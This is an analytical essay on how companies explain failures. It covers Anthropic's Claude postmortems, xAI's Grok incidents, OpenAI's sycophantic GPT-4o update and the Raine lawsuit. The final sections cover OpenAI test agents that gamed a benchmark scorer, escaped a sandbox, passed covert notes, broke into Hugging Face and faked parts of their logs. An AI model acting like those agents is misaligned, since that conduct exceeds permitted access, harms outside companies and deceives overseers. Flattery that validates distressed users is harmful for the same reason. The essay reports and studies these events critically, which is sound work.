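The NTSB's investigation probably did more to prevent future crashes than the prosecution of Vasquez. As the agency shared its concerns, Uber put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that alerted supervisors when an operator looked away, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and created a safety department. Uber's internal and external reviews recommended many of the same changes, so the NTSB was not solely responsible for them. The changes were not tested for long, because Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's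 robotaxis in December 2024, citing the cost and the competition.

Prosecutors said after the Cruise settlement that companies with self-driving cars must be "fully truthful" in their reports to regulators, Claims Journal reported. The penalties give companies a reason to describe a crash accurately, but the duty covers only the crash. Uber could have met that duty in 2018 by describing the car's movements and the operator's phone use, without mentioning that managers had stopped putting a second person in the car.

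## Product failures explained by Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI each published explanations of why their chatbots had failed. The disclosures were voluntary, unlike Cruise's crash reports to NHTSA. The companies mostly wrote them like software postmortems, even when the failure was a chatbot praising Hitler or flattering people in distress.

### Faults in Anthropic's Claude

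In early August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, began complaining that its answers had got worse. On 12 September, Anthropic promised in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, to publish a postmortem the following week, and it did so on 17 September. snowan's summary, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, names Sam McAllister as the postmortem's author.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the complaints to three bugs. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model until a routine change on 29 August made it worse, and two days later it affected 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English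 answers.

The third bug was a good example of what Reason called a latent condition. In December 2024, engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the word Claude was most likely to write next, and they added a workaround. They removed it the following August because they believed they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely words, and without it some users started getting bad answers.

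Anthropic admits that its tests missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. It promises more sensitive tests and continuous testing on the systems that serve customers. In the postmortem, Anthropic blames nobody, offers users no refund, and denies that it lowers Claude's quality when demand is high.

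Seven months later, Anthropic explained another decline in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026. The report again describes three causes, but the first was a deliberate choice. On 4 March, the company reduced how long Claude Code reasons by default, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Anthropic calls this "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it on 7 April. The other two causes were a bug that kept deleting Claude's record of its own reasoning and an instruction to write shorter answers. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop in performance.

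This time, Anthropic gave every subscriber a fresh usage allowance, which was modest compensation, but GitLab had offered its users nothing. Some customers were still angry. Fortune (2026) quoted one who said Anthropic had "gaslit users and pretended nothing was wrong", and another who appreciated the postmortem but did not trust that the problems were over. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argued that developers need information during an incident, not a detailed explanation weeks later. It also accused Anthropic of silently degrading the tool for seven weeks. That is unfair in the case of the March change, which Anthropic had explained in a message inside the program. But the company hadn't told users that the change would make Claude Code noticeably worse, because its own tests had shown only a slight loss.

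Anthropic said in the first postmortem, in September, that it was building tests that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one, yet in March its tests again failed at first to reproduce the problems users described. Anthropic may have kept its September promises and still missed the new faults, because the promises concerned the servers that run the model and the faults were in the Claude Code software. Readers can't tell whether it kept them, because neither postmortem gives owners or deadlines for the fixes, and the second doesn't mention the earlier promises.

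### xAI's explanations of Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people on Musk's social network, X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics.

xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. According to the statement, which 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reproduced, someone made the change at about 3:15 a.m. and it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI added that the change had "circumvented" its code review, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported, and promised new checks on what employees could alter.

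xAI's explanation depends on a culprit, so it is not blameless, although the company did not name the person. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI also did not say what had happened to the personnel involved. A just-culture policy could well allow punishment for deliberately evading a review. But "unauthorized" also implies that the company did not want this to happen, which nobody outside xAI could check without knowing who made the change and why. xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025), so it already knew that one person could alter Grok's instructions without approval, yet this was still possible three months later. Whoever was in charge of fixing that bears more responsibility than the statement suggests.

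On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Several days later, xAI apologised for "the horrific behavior that many experienced". It now blamed "deprecated code", old code that should no longer have been in use. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said an update containing this code had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. LatestLY (2025) reported that the code was active for 16 hours and that xAI described it as separate from the underlying language model. xAI also quoted some of the instructions at fault, including one that began "You tell it like it is", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

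Someone wrote those instructions, but xAI did not say who, why the company had dropped them or how they came back. It also didn't call this change unauthorised, so either reviewers had approved the update or the checks promised in May did not cover it. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that over the 4 July weekend xAI had told Grok to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims. She thought Grok's instructions had probably played a part in the hate speech. That instruction was a recent xAI policy, and the company's explanation about old code drew attention away from it.

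Journalists could see the July instruction because xAI had started publishing Grok's system prompts after the May incident. Publishing them was the most useful result of any of xAI's statements, because it let outsiders compare the company's next explanation with some of the instructions it had given the chatbot.

xAI posted the July apology from Grok's own account, where the chatbot also publishes its automatic replies. Maginative (2025) had to infer that the apology was an official statement and not something Grok had generated. A company that wants to be held to its promises should at least make clear that it is the one making them.

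### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI monitored the update for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It then published two explanations within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback", but does not describe how OpenAI tested the update or why it approved it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called this post "relatively thin", but he was delighted with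 the second, which reminded him of "a good outage postmortem".

That second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), appeared on 2 May and starts by explaining how OpenAI trains its models. The model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them using several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Training then makes the model more likely to write responses that score well. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to reward agreement, and in what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

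OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the new model.
- Expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, did not specifically report sycophancy. Some were worried about a change in tone and style, and some said that the model "felt" slightly off.

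OpenAI then had to choose between the favorable numbers and the testers' unease. It writes that "we decided to launch the model" because users had responded well, and that "this was the wrong call". OpenAI acknowledges that it made a decision with evidence on both sides, whereas CrowdStrike never explained why it had sent its update to every customer at once, and GitLab's questions ended at a task nobody had been assigned.

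The testers' comments were vague, though they look like a clear warning in hindsight, and a manager who held back every update that felt slightly off would release very few. But OpenAI could have seen a weakness in its evidence before the launch. It had trained the model partly to win users' approval, and its A/B tests also relied on ratings and preferences, so a flattering model would do well on both. The good A/B result was therefore weak evidence against sycophancy, and the testers were the only people in the process likely to notice sycophancy. OpenAI partly acknowledges this when it says that its A/B tests lacked the right signals, but it doesn't explain why nobody raised the problem before the launch, even though the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and had researchers working on emotional reliance.

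The testers also had little formal power. The tests that could stop a launch focused mostly on people using the model to cause harm. OpenAI tracked problems such as deception, but mainly to measure its progress. After the rollback, it promised to treat behaviour, including personality and reliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates before launch, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

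These changes are sensible, and the first corrects the rule that gave the testers' concerns so little weight. But like Anthropic, OpenAI names no owner or deadline for any of them. In August it reported that its next model, GPT-5, was less sycophantic, which suggests that it had worked on the problem but does not show whether the new launch rule works. The clearest evidence would be a launch that OpenAI delayed because testers were uneasy, but a company has little reason to announce such a delay.

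### Who "we" refers to

In its account of the launch, OpenAI calls the testers who had doubts "they" and the people who overruled them "we". It does not say whether "we" means a product manager, a committee or the chief executive. It also does not say whether anyone argued for waiting, whether the decision-makers heard the testers' concerns directly, or whether a competitor's release or a deadline affected the choice.

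OpenAI should answer to its users as a company, and writing "we" makes clear that it accepts responsibility. Naming a mid-level manager could have exposed that person to abuse from thousands of strangers while their superiors escaped notice. But OpenAI could have given job titles, or said how senior the decision-makers were, without naming anyone. Readers need that information to judge the remedy. Involving senior staff might be the right fix if a junior team approved the launch on its own. But if senior executives overruled the testers to meet a deadline, a rule that lets "we" block a launch would leave the decision with those same executives.

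| Account | Where it appeared | Decision admitted | Person blamed | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Engineering blog | Relying too heavily on unreliable tests | Nobody | Users who got worse answers |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Engineering blog | Trading some quality for speed | Nobody | Subscribers, who got a new usage allowance |
| xAI, May 2025 | X | None | Whoever made the unauthorised change | Not mentioned |
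| xAI, July 2025 | Grok's account on X | None | Nobody | The "many" who experienced Grok's behaviour |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Company website | Launching despite testers' unease | Nobody | Users in general, through possible risks to mental health |

The missing names hardly matter to Anthropic's customers, who lost time and some money, could mostly judge the technical explanation for themselves, and could switch to another product. OpenAI's failure was more serious because it could affect people who didn't know that anything was wrong. The company acknowledges that sycophancy can raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, but its posts describe no one who came to harm, while journalists were finding such people. A newspaper article about users whom ChatGPT's answers had sent "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which compares OpenAI's statements with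 its actions.

### The Raine family's lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. They allege that over several months ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant, validated his suicidal thoughts, helped him plan his death and discouraged him from telling his family.

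He died two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update, so it played no part in his death. His family argues that GPT-4o had been dangerous since its launch in May 2024. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their lawyers at Edelson PC, the death "was not a glitch" but the predictable result of deliberate design choices, including "heightened sycophancy" and a memory that stored personal details. OpenAI's May post gives this some support, since it shows that the company knew before the April update that sycophancy was a risk in GPT-4o. The post does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew the model could endanger a suicidal teenager.

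The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT originally refused outright to discuss self-harm, but that five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI instructed it to give users who raised the subject space to feel heard and not to end the conversation. It alleges that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to take extra care instead. The family's lawyers argue that the company made these changes to keep people using the product.

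OpenAI describes its approach very differently. It says that since early 2023 it has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions, to respond with empathy and to direct people towards help. This approach is reasonable in one respect, because a flat refusal could leave a distressed person feeling rejected. But it is clearly risky to tell a chatbot to continue a conversation that a person would interrupt to get help. The dispute depends partly on why OpenAI changed its instructions and what its staff said about the risks, which internal documents could show.

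Besides Altman, the defendants include "John Doe Employees 1-10", placeholders for executives, managers and engineers whose names the family does not yet know. The complaint accuses them of cutting safety testing short to release GPT-4o early and overriding recommendations to delay. The May post attributed a launch decision only to "we". The Raines' lawyers want to name up to ten individuals, and a court can order OpenAI to hand over the records that would identify them.

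### OpenAI's public explanation and its defence in court

OpenAI published a post about people in crisis on the day the Raines sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The post, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" but does not name Adam Raine. In it, OpenAI admits that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT gives a hotline number when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it eventually gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also says that its filters had sometimes let through content they should have blocked, because they rated it as less serious than it was.

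OpenAI answered the lawsuit on 25 November. Its lawyers called the death a tragedy but wrote that a full reading of the chat history showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). They said Adam had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, and that he had reached out to people he trusted but felt ignored. They also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, Claims Journal reported.

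OpenAI's lawyers also argued that the teen's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT had at least partly caused any harm. TechSpot reported that they pointed to OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid asking ChatGPT for advice on self-harm. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, they also said he had disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety.

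OpenAI's two accounts do not strictly contradict each other. The August post describes a general weakness, not a particular case, so the company could consistently argue that the weakness did not cause this death. Defendants also commonly plead every defence they might need because they risk losing any they leave out. The reasons for a suicide are hard to establish, and a history of suicidal thoughts is relevant to whether ChatGPT caused it.

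Even so, the August post weakens two of the arguments. The first relies on the count of more than 100 referrals to help. In OpenAI's own example, ChatGPT responds correctly at first but fails many messages later, so many correct responses do not show that the safeguards held. A court would need to know what ChatGPT wrote between the referrals, especially towards the end. The second argument is "unforeseeable use". OpenAI had trained its models for conversations about self-harm since early 2023 and tested their answers on suicide before launches, so it almost certainly foresaw that distressed teenagers would raise the subject and that some would break the terms of use.

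The misuse argument is close to what Reason called the person approach, applied to a customer instead of an employee. In a systems-focused review, OpenAI would conclude that the safeguard should have been designed for users who try to get around it. It took that view in the August post, where it promised to strengthen protections in long conversations and never suggested that users were to blame. In court, where it might have to pay, its lawyers attributed the harm largely to the user.

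OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published on the same day as its court filing, expresses sympathy for the Raines but says that the company, as a defendant, has to respond to their allegations. It says that the complaint quoted selectively from Adam's chats and that OpenAI's filing supplies the missing context, including "difficult facts" about his mental health. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal. In an update on 17 December, it reported that the family wanted to keep only a selected portion of them sealed.

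The argument over the transcripts shows that a lawsuit has one advantage over a published postmortem, which is that each side can challenge the other's choice of evidence and a judge decides what the public may see. No user could make OpenAI release the testers' comments on the April update. But the lawsuit is hard on the family, because their son's most private conversations have become evidence in a public dispute.

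### Later safeguards and the state of the case

According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in autumn 2025 that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable even in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes further updates meant to help ChatGPT notice when risk builds up gradually. These posts address the weakness in long conversations that OpenAI admitted in August 2025, and so provide better evidence of follow-through than most postmortems do. But OpenAI chose the tests and defined what counts as a good response. Because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, even a low failure rate could affect many people.

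The lawsuit has moved more slowly. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), issued on 3 February, joined the Raines' case with eleven other suits against OpenAI so that one judge could manage them all. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused all twelve cases until the court system assigned that judge. During the pause, neither side could file new discovery motions, which could delay the Raines' efforts to identify the unnamed employees.

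By July 2026 there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers told the new judge that the total could soon reach 50 or more. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the judge was only beginning to plan how to handle them and that the litigation could last for years. A court has therefore not yet tested the Raines' account of how their son died or OpenAI's denial that ChatGPT caused his death.

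State governments have now sued OpenAI as well. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that the attorneys general of Arizona, Iowa and six other states announced separate but coordinated cases against the company on 14 October 2026. Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families in several of the California cases, announced three more suits there, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

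## Three reports on the OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face

Adam Raine's parents could seek OpenAI's internal records only by suing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was in a stronger position than Raine's parents because it had its own records and could publish them. By the end of August, Hugging Face, OpenAI, and a group of outside researchers whom OpenAI had invited into its offices had each written a long report on the intrusion.

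### The intrusion and its discovery

An agent is an AI model that works through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents off the internet, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Many of the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat, left one another messages on an internal OpenAI system, and eventually got out of the sandbox.

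In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives these dates:

- 8 July: Agents reached the public internet.
- 11 to 13 July: They broke into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the intrusion without naming a culprit.
- 17 July: OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data.
- 19 July: An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems prompted an investigation.
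- 20 July: OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible and told Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI admitted this publicly.

Hugging Face had already brought in the FBI by the time it and OpenAI linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the units that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They took credentials for several internal systems, copied four private code repositories and read some private data. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, which never took effect, and misused a few accounts and one application belonging to customers of other companies. OpenAI says that the incident did not affect its own customers' data. Its report gives no estimate of what the intrusion cost Hugging Face and contains no apology or offer of compensation.

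### What each report covers

Hugging Face published its report on 29 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as a few pages shorter than OpenAI's but more technical, with lines of code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped out what it could do (Fortune, 2026). A victim has little reason to play down an attack, so this is fairly good support for OpenAI's claim that the agents were trying to get a test score, not do damage. Hugging Face's records could show what the agents did once they arrived, but not what OpenAI's staff had known beforehand.

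OpenAI took longer to report. Within days of its admission, AI executives were publicly demanding more detail (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI staff gave an interim account at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*), and the company published its 37-page report on 26 August. OpenAI had brought in CrowdStrike, the security firm behind the faulty update of 2024, to help validate its main findings. CrowdStrike worked for OpenAI's outside lawyers, an arrangement that can let a company keep an expert's own conclusions confidential.

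OpenAI is most candid about how it trained the agents. It found that training had sometimes rewarded them for cheating. One agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and got a good score. This kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. OpenAI also found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI could have left all of this out if it had wanted only to protect its reputation.

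However, Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents, or even the examples of the agents' messages that its staff had shown at Black Hat.

The 91-page outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on the same day. It was written by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning, and also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of those had joined the attack. Around 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public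 can use.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The intrusion into its own systems | Events from May to July, and planned fixes | The agents' behaviour, mostly from 7 to 13 July |
| Evidence | Its own records, including code | Internal logs and the agents' reasoning | Transcripts and messages supplied by OpenAI |
| Main omissions | Events inside OpenAI | The agents' instructions and messages, and any pressure to release models | OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and fixes |
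| Decisions by OpenAI's staff | Beyond the reach of its records | A few, without saying who made them or why | Outside the agreed scope |

### Disagreements about the agents

OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make this check.

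The difference matters for prevention. Hiding the answers better might stop agents from breaking into other companies to steal them, but it would not help much if the agents break in to conceal cheating that has already succeeded.

The two reports also differ on whether agents altered the records of what they had done. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The outside team found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had successfully faked part of the record, always in small tests, and suspected that there were more. The two statements may refer to different logs or periods. But OpenAI does not mention these cases, so someone who read only its report would probably think the records were intact.

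The outside researchers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job. Readers can therefore use their findings to check what OpenAI said about the agents, but not what it said about its own staff.

### The earlier warnings

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's report as showing that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI describes three occasions before the intrusion when staff saw part of the problem.

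Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom it told. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after agents overloaded an internal service and knocked it offline, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI shut the service down and rebuilt it with some of the weaknesses removed. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet the next day.

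Responders had identified the message board eight days before the 5 July response, but OpenAI writes that at the time of that response, the board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made the same point in a post on X that WIRED quoted. When WIRED asked why nobody had told the leaders, an OpenAI spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, the company could have responded earlier, and said it was working on improvements.

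In May, agents leaving notes for one another may have looked like a curiosity, and the team that saw it could not have known where it would lead. That is a fair defence of what happened then, but a weaker defence of the decision on 27 June, because the responders understood at the time roughly what the agents were doing, and someone still advised letting the test run. To judge that advice fairly, a reader would need to know what the on-call staff had been told to look for and whether they had the authority to stop a test.

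In its plan of action, OpenAI promises to define which behaviour staff must escalate and to "clarify decision rights" over pausing a test, so the on-call staff may well have had no clear rules to follow. OpenAI presents clearer rules only as an improvement, whereas a good systems-focused review would have presented the lack of them as a cause of the failure. The company adds that it is still examining how it handled the early signals. Like most of the companies that have published postmortems, it names no owner or deadline for its fixes.

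Leaving out the names of the on-call staff was right, because they were probably junior to the people who set the rules. But the anonymity also protects the leaders. OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart on 7 July, two days after responders found that agents controlled part of its research systems.

The wording also directs attention to the agents. OpenAI describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which included impossible tasks and unusually persistent models. In *What Happened*, the AI commentator Zvi had already told much of the same story as a list of things OpenAI did or failed to do. In his account, OpenAI gave the models impossible tasks without checking the tasks first, gave the models no credit for pointing out the mistake, and either had no monitor that could detect their hacking attempts or ignored what the monitor found. Zvi is a little too hard on OpenAI about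 the tasks, because it can be difficult to tell an impossible task from a very hard one. But his version makes clear that people set up the test, and it avoids blaming the computer as if nobody had designed or supervised it, a habit Nissenbaum warned about.

### Pressure to release models on time

OpenAI's report has chapters on lessons for security and for alignment (making models behave as intended) but none on management, and it never mentions release schedules. On 29 September, The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the intrusion, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the article, which reports that executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come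 out on time. The employees said that OpenAI introduced no extra security measures.

According to *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the same article, employees said that OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Stuckey made many of the everyday security decisions, and that chief executive Sam Altman was not closely involved.

The employees warned about a gap much like the one OpenAI acknowledges. The company says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says such monitoring had previously focused on its staff's use of coding agents, not on research tests. It does not explain why, but a plausible reason, based on the emails, is that executives did not want to slow the tests down.

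This is not proof. The research model behind most of the attack was not due for release, so a launch date may not have driven the tests that went wrong. But the report should have included the emails, because executives had received a specific warning about monitoring, and poor monitoring then let the intrusion go unnoticed for a week. Readers learned of the warning only because employees told a newspaper without authorisation.

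### The terms of the outside inquiry

Wijk and colleagues set out the terms of their access in unusual detail:

- They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data.
- OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.
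- The two sides agreed on seven questions, all about the agents and the test. OpenAI asked for the one about whether ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour.
- The agreement left out OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry.
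- METR took no payment, but it accepted free API credits, which pay for the use of OpenAI's models. The team used about $400,000 worth.

The team's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but the company used its right to redact and allowed only thirty word-for-word excerpts in the public version. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The researchers state that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments.

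### Whether the inquiry was independent

There is a strong case against calling this an independent investigation, based mostly on the researchers' own disclosures. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, supplied all the internal evidence and had a veto over what the public could read. Unlike the NTSB, the researchers could not decide what to investigate. The sighting of the message board in May fell outside the chosen dates, and the researchers' questions did not cover what staff did about the alert in June. The researchers also could not run the main model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

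The researchers also depended on OpenAI for their analysis. The transcripts were far too long to read by hand, so the team used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. The free credits are less of a problem in themselves, because METR spent them on studying OpenAI's data and could not keep them as income. But METR could not have done the work in the time available without them.

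The researchers write in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. They deserve credit for admitting the influence, but the pressure is strongest where a finding would most embarrass the company, and readers can't tell which passages the researchers softened.

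METR argues that the arrangement worked and that other companies should copy it, calling the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' reasoning intact, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. At first the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the team objected that these were incomplete, OpenAI provided a much larger set. The team checked this set by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to its transcript. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. The team also published a conclusion about the agents' motives that differed from OpenAI's.

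They are right about the part of the incident they studied. The public knows much more about what the agents did and why than it would from OpenAI's report alone, and a team that had insisted on unlimited access might have received none. The precedent is less attractive as a standard for outside investigations, because a company could invite respected researchers to examine its software, keep them away from its managers, and let the public assume they had examined both.

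Future inquiries could avoid some of these problems without a change in the law. For example, a company could agree to let investigators choose the dates, limit its redactions to security risks and trade secrets, or let investigators interview the staff who handled the earlier alerts. If the on-call staff had only followed unclear rules, OpenAI would have lost little by allowing those interviews.

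### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the intrusion, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak, who wrote that talking to METR was his job, said the company told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR.

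The third, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. They also accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

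OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the intrusion. It may have had good reasons. A company that opens its records to outsiders needs rules about who can share what, and even a just-culture policy would allow it to dismiss someone who deliberately broke them. But OpenAI has not published its specific reasons, so its remaining staff cannot tell whether Korbak broke a clear rule or lost his job for being too helpful to the investigators. The contact for the next outside inquiry therefore has good reason to be more guarded than he was.

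## Lawsuits, subpoenas and new disclosure rules after the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI set the terms on which METR's researchers and their colleague saw its records of the intrusion. State attorneys general and courts can demand evidence without OpenAI's permission, and some officials began asking for it before OpenAI published a detailed account.

### Early demands for records

By 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own, fifteen state attorneys general had formally told the company to keep every record of the incident. *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* (Stan, 2026) reported that the demand covered any notes an agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping the company's controls. Such a notice makes it risky to delete logs that a court may later want, but it does not force a company to hand anything over.

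OpenAI published its long report three weeks later, when its lawyers must have known that fifteen states might read it as evidence. The report still disclosed some damaging facts, including the warnings OpenAI's staff had seen in May, June and early July. The legal threat may help to explain why the report left out executives and release schedules.

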